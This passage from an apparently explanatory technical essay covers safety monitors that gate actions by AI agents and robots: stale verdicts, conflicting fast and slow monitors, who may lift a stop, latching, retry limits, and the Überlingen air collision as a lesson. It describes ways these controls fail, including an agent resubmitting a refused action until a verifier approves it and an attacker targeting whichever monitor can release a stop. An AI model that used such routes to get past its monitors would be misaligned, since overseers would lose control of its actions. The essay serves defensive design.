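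The simplest test is whether the record's version number, which goes up with every change, has changed since the record was read. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) show in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that this test also blocks actions that are still safe. In their example, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot that it has read as validated. If an audit then adds a note to the snapshot, the version changes but the promotion is still fine. If a later validation fails, the version also changes, and the promotion would now do harm. A version check stops the promotion in both cases, whereas checking the facts that the decision depends on, here whether the snapshot is still eligible, stops it only in the second.

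Zheng and colleagues place this check at the point of the write. If the software checks and writes in separate steps, someone can change the record in the short gap between them and invalidate the approval. Such a check also prevents harm only if the designer has listed all the relevant facts. The version check needs no list, so it's the better choice when the designer can't say which facts matter.

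The slow reasoner can return its approval together with the conditions it relies on, for example that the branch is merged and nobody has pushed to it since. Ordinary code or the fast monitor can then check those conditions immediately before the action. In the driving system Steins;Gate Drive, the supervisor similarly compares traffic with an earlier forecast at every step.

A recheck is usually worthwhile. If a share q of approvals has expired and a recheck catches them all, it is worthwhile when the harm from acting on an expired approval exceeds 1/q times the recheck's overhead. That threshold is about 4 times the overhead at DeltaIoT's 24% and about 29 times at SimDex's 3.4%. Few consequential actions fall below either threshold when the recheck is a database query that takes a few milliseconds.

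### Outdated alarms

The rules so far are stricter about an old "safe" verdict than about an old "unsafe" one. If a "safe" is out of date, the system may run into a hazard. If an "unsafe" is out of date, the system waits when it could have continued, and the next verdict can correct this. In the cost-of-waiting rule, H is the loss from the first error and C is the loss from the second, so a designer who expects H to be much larger should let "safe" verdicts expire sooner than "unsafe" ones.

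When waiting is itself dangerous, an outdated "unsafe" verdict can do as much damage as an outdated "safe" one, so it needs an expiry time just as short. Shraga and colleagues point out that holding an action isn't inherently safe. Suppose a slow model rejects restarting a server because customers' jobs are still running on it. A minute later the jobs have moved elsewhere, the server is failing, and the old rejection prolongs the outage. The same applies to any action meant to prevent harm, such as a repair or an evasive manoeuvre.

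An old alarm can also do harm through the fallback it triggers. Suppose a car's slow reasoner reports an obstacle ahead and recommends moving to the left lane. Ten seconds later, the obstacle may still be there, but the left lane may have filled up. The "unsafe" verdict is still a good reason to slow down, but the lane change is a new action based on an old observation, so the system should check it like any other action.

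## Conflicting verdicts and who may lift a stop

Two verdicts can disagree even when both have arrived and are still current. In the invented example, this happens in about 59,000 of a million actions. In 49,495 of them the fast monitor raises an alarm and the slow reasoner answers "safe", and in 9,585 the monitor raises no alarm and the reasoner judges the action unsafe.

| View | Fast alarm, slow "safe" | Fast "safe", slow alarm |
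| --- | --- | --- |
| OR rule | stop | stop |
| Confirmation rule | continue | continue |
| Hold rule | release | stop, if the slow reasoner examined the action at all |
| Cost-of-waiting rule | stop if the hazard would do more than about 1,100 times the damage of a stop | stop if it would do more than about 100 times the damage |

The thresholds in the last row are the ratios of harmless actions to hazards in each group (49,450 to 45 and 9,490 to 95). Nobody is waiting for a verdict now, so the alternative to continuing is a full stop instead of a ten-second pause. Suppose a stop takes up five minutes of someone's time. Deleting the only copy of a database loses 1,000 hours of work, which is 12,000 times as bad, so the system should stop in both conflicts. Overwriting a day's work is 96 times as bad, so the system should continue in both, though with a slow alarm it's nearly a tie.

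When the two monitors disagree, an alarm from the slow reasoner is about 11 times as likely to be real as an alarm from the fast monitor, yet the OR and confirmation rules treat the two conflicts alike. The confirmation rule does not act on the slow reasoner's alarm, although the slow reasoner is the more accurate monitor. Under that rule, however, the slow reasoner would normally not have examined an action that the fast monitor rated safe.

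These ratios assume that both monitors check for the same hazards and make independent errors. A "safe" verdict from Sentinel's video model, for example, would be little evidence against an alarm over jerky movement.

### The power to stop and the power to release

A designer can assign the power to stop the system separately from the power to release it. A wrong stop usually wastes only time, whereas a wrong release lets the hazard continue after the alarm has been dismissed. That's a good reason to let either monitor stop the system but only one release it.

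If a "safe" from either monitor could lift a stop instead, any mistaken "safe" from the fast monitor would restart the system during an emergency. The fast monitor returns ten verdicts a second and misses 10% of hazards. If its errors are independent from one check to the next, it will return at least one mistaken "safe" within a second in 65% of real emergencies (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Clustered errors would lower that figure, but a stop that a single mistaken verdict can cancel gives little protection.

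Requiring a "safe" verdict from both monitors has the opposite fault. As with AESOP, a harmless object that stays in view may set off the fast monitor repeatedly. The system then never resumes unless the slow reasoner's verdict overrides the fast monitor's.

The fast monitor shouldn't be able to lift stops that the slow reasoner ordered, since it may have already passed the same action. One workable arrangement is to let only someone ranked above the monitor that ordered a stop lift it. The slow reasoner can then lift the fast monitor's stops, and a person can lift either's. In the example, the slow reasoner would deal with 49,495 stops per million actions and leave 10,940 for a person, of which 8.7% would be for real hazards. A person would still have to review one in every 91 actions, which is too many for a busy coding agent.

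Whoever can lift a stop becomes the main target for an attacker who wants a harmful action to run. If the slow reasoner can lift the fast monitor's stops, an attacker who sets off the monitor's alarm has to fool only the slow reasoner.

### The Überlingen collision

Any such ranking fails if the people or programs that act on the verdicts don't all follow the same one. The best-known example is the collision of a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, which killed all 71 people on board the two planes. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigators.

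Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic collision warning system. It first alerts the pilots to nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs them to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The slower source of instructions was an air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested.

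| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "descend" to the Boeing and "climb" to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
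| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend when their advisory came. The co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb, and the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller's second call ended the discussion. Both aircraft descended from about 36,000 feet until they collided.

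The collision would have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source. The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have averted it if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if the Tupolev had followed TCAS and the Boeing had followed the controller, because he had given the Boeing no new instruction and it would have stayed level while the Tupolev climbed. Instead, the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended.

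The rules in force didn't settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". A technical annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the BFU thought an annex was a poor place for such an instruction. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow its advisories without delay. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, but it was not legally binding on either operator.

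### A shared order of priority

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it, unless complying would be too dangerous. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, reports that ICAO now gives TCAS priority over air traffic control when the two conflict.

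A little arithmetic shows why sharing the order matters so much. Suppose that each crew, when the sources conflict, independently follows TCAS with probability q. The chance that the two crews follow different sources is

2q(1 − q).

At q = 0.9, that is 18% of conflicts. If half of those cases send both aircraft the same way, the mixture alone causes a dangerous manoeuvre in 9% of conflicts. Requiring both crews to always follow the same source removes that risk and leaves only the source's own errors. Following a source that was wrong in 5% of conflicts would still be better than letting each crew judge for itself, even if the other source were slightly more accurate.

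There were reasons for the order, though. TCAS issues its instructions in matching pairs, while the controller had addressed only one aircraft. His information was also older, since he couldn't have recognised the Boeing's descent on his screen until the update at 21:35:12, 16 seconds after the advisories. The BFU argues that an advisory appears only when other safeguards have failed, and that checking with the controller could use up the time left for the manoeuvre.

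People don't always follow a written rule. A news item that Squawk7777 (2013) posted in a pilots' forum describes a 2011 near-collision close to Bern, in which one crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

Überlingen doesn't show that a software monitor's fast verdict should win. TCAS calculates from exchanged altitudes and measured distances, whereas a learned detector relies on patterns, and in the invented example 98% of its alarms are false. The controller wasn't reviewing the TCAS alarm, because nothing transmitted the advisories to the ground and he didn't know about it. A slow reasoner can receive the fast monitor's alarm and the evidence behind it. Neither aircraft could stop, so the dispute was over which way to move, while most monitors return only "safe"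 or "unsafe".

The biggest difference is that two crews had to make matching choices, while a single program that receives both verdicts chooses alone. Mismatched choices become possible again when several components act on the verdicts. For example, an agent might resume after a slow "safe" while the server that runs its tools still obeys the fast alarm, leaving a task half done. Robots that share a workspace are even closer to the crews' situation. In such systems every component needs the same priority rule, even if each has its own monitors.

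### Keeping a stop in force

A latched stop stays in force until someone with the authority to lift it does so, even if the alarm that caused it has stopped. Without a latch, a real alarm that appears in only one observation has no lasting effect.

At 21:35:00 a computer in the Zurich control room sounded a conflict alert once. The alert required no acknowledgement, and nobody heard it. The BFU recommended that the alert sound until the controller acknowledges it, although a warning at 21:35:00 would probably have come too late to help. Acknowledging an alarm is also different from lifting a stop, because a driver who silences a warning shows that they heard it, but the road may still be blocked.

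Latching makes false alarms more expensive, since each one now needs a decision. But leaving it out can make the system alternate between stopping and resuming, which wears out machinery and can leave software tasks half finished. The minimum dwell time used in Simplex controllers is one remedy. TCAS has a stricter set of conditions for reversing an advisory from "climb" to "descend" or the other way round:

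- At least 9 seconds have passed since the original advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remain before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- The predicted separation is greater in the new direction than in the old one, and exceeds 100 feet.

According to the BFU, these conditions exist to prevent frequent reversals and so maintain trust in the system. But the situation at Überlingen didn't meet them, so TCAS never issued a reversal, even though the Tupolev was moving against its advisory.

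The 100-foot margin is an example of hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for switching and switching back. A monitor that stops a robot when its anomaly score exceeds 0.8 could require the score to fall below 0.6 before the robot resumes. A score that wavers around 0.8 then causes one stop instead of many. Hysteresis and a dwell time should delay only the release, since delaying a new stop would remove the advantage of a fast monitor.

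In a control loop, a new alarm often comes soon after a release, since the example's fast monitor raises a false alarm about every two seconds at ten checks a second. It is better for the release to record what the slow reasoner cleared than for the system to ignore all alarms for a few seconds, which would keep it moving but also hide a new hazard. If the new alarm concerns the same object in the same situation, the slow reasoner has already assessed it, and another alarm from the same detector adds little evidence. If it concerns something else, it should stop the system as any other alarm would.

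A detector that returns only a score can't distinguish a new alarm from a repeated one. The designer can then treat every alarm as new but limit repeated stops, so that a third stop within a minute stays in force until a person resets it. Claude Code's auto mode similarly limits consecutive denials.

### Any veto rejects

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes a design for mobile networks that sends some disagreements straight to a person. A language model proposes changes to the network, such as switching off a radio cell at night to save energy, and a separate program, the executor, decides whether each change goes ahead.

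The executor starts with local checks. These can approve a proposal, reject it or send it on for more evidence, in which case several verifiers vote. One may check the load on nearby cells, for instance, and another the service promised to customers. The votes lead to one of three outcomes:

- If every verifier approves, the proposal passes to the remaining checks.
- If any verifier vetoes it, the executor rejects it.
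- If nobody vetoes it but approval isn't unanimous, a person decides.

The veto works like an OR rule, with an extra vote for a verifier that is unsure. The local checks take about 3 milliseconds and the path with extra evidence takes about 1.8 seconds. The change waits for both, so the slow stage doesn't have to be interrupted. A local rejection is final for that submission, so the verifiers cannot release what the fast stage has stopped.

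In simulated tests, Liu and colleagues compared the design with six others, each tuned to keep unsafe actions below 5% of decision points. The design carried out unsafe actions at just under 1% of decision points in both an energy-saving task and a service-protection task, and passed 5.0% and 4.5% of decisions to a person, respectively. In the energy-saving task, a simpler executor that refused changes when a cell was too busy did better, with the same rate of unsafe actions, a higher energy score and no need for a person. In the service-protection task, the simpler executor hardly acted at all.

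These tests say little about whether vetoes catch hazards. The votes were random draws, and each verifier's chance of a veto was

0.05 + 0.3 × risk score + 0.2 × network load.

With both quantities at 0.5, a verifier vetoes 30% of proposals. If the votes are independent, two verifiers together reject 51% and send 5% to a person, while four reject 76% and send 4%. Adding verifiers therefore mostly adds rejections. The simulation left out the person's decision, effort and delay, so it can't show whether sending unresolved cases to a person makes the network safer.

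In their design, Liu and colleagues pay more attention than most to what happens after a rejection. Without a limit on retries, an agent could resubmit a refused action until a verifier happens to approve it. If a slow reasoner misses 5% of hazards and its errors are independent each time, a hazard has a 19% chance of getting through in four attempts and a 71% chance in 24. Liu and colleagues allow three retries, and only if something relevant has changed, such as a corrected field or a new network state. A person takes over after two consecutive resubmissions without progress.

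In tests on scripted proposals, when no acceptable version existed, the executor ended every case after at most two evaluations, and it ended half of the cases by calling a person. A planner that used the reasons for rejection but had no retry limit was still trying after 24 submissions in half the cases. When a proposal could be repaired, both methods always succeeded, but the executor took longer because it paused between attempts.

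A related experiment on emulated radio equipment used a lock that keeps other programs from changing a resource while one program has exclusive use of it. Intrusions occurred in 66 of 72 test periods without the lock and in none with it. But because the lock didn't distinguish between owners, it also refused 368 requests from programs that held the exclusive right. A latched stop can fail in the same way if it doesn't record who ordered it and who may lift it.

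### Why "unknown" is unavoidable

The third vote is more than a convenience. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove that some monitors need a third output. They consider a monitor that collects reports from several parts of a system, called nodes, and want it to have three properties:

- It is sound if it never reports a violation that didn't happen and never gives an all-clear when one did.
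- It is decisive if it never answers "unknown".
- It is available if it always answers by its deadline.

No monitor can always give a definite and correct verdict by a deadline if the evidence for a violation comes from at least two nodes and an attacker can suppress messages. Suppose a company forbids its agents to read a private file and then e-mail a stranger. The mail server reports an e-mail to a stranger, and the file server reports nothing. Perhaps nobody read the file, or perhaps someone did and an attacker blocked the report. The monitor receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer by the deadline. Either definite verdict would be wrong in one of the cases, so the monitor can be sure of avoiding an error only by answering "unknown".

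The proof relies on three assumptions, and its result no longer holds if any one of them is dropped. If a single node has all the evidence, it can decide by itself. If messages always arrive within a known time, silence after that time shows that nothing happened. If there is no deadline, the monitor can wait. Kekatos and colleagues also assume that nodes never forge reports, so an alarm based on the reports received is always right. Because an alarm needs only enough evidence to prove the violation, while an all-clear needs complete evidence, the proof supports separating the power to stop from the power to release. However, alarms from the fast monitors discussed here are not guaranteed to be right.

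Kekatos and colleagues' monitor checks whether its evidence is complete by using a short periodic message from each node that gives the number of the node's latest event. It gives an all-clear only for the period that these messages cover. In tests with a simulated swarm of four robots, a central monitor without this safeguard gave three false all-clears in nine incidents, while their monitor gave none. The messages accounted for 24 of the 364 bytes each node sent per reporting period. When the researchers removed them, the monitor gave a false all-clear in 25 of 72 checks.

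A monitor that answers "unknown" can also miss violations. In tests that included deliberate faults, the monitor answered "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks when the nodes sent all their event reports. When they sent only half, it answered "unknown" in all 69, so it remained sound but never detected the violation.

The monitor also needs a record of which nodes are supposed to report. Zurich's controllers normally had a visual conflict warning on their screens, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Maintenance work had disabled it that night, but nothing on the screens showed this, and the controller didn't know. To him, a disabled warning system looked the same as one that had found no conflict. A system with two monitors should therefore record a disabled monitor's verdict as missing, never as "safe".

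The theorem doesn't apply directly to a slow reasoner that is still working, because the missing information is the result of a computation rather than a report of an event. But the same argument works. Five seconds into a ten-second review, a case that will end in "safe" can look exactly like one that will end in "unsafe", so "pending" needs its own value.

In the theorem, a time limit removes that need because silence after the limit means that no event occurred. It doesn't remove the need here, because a slow reasoner that misses its limit has only failed to answer, so its verdict has to stay "unknown".
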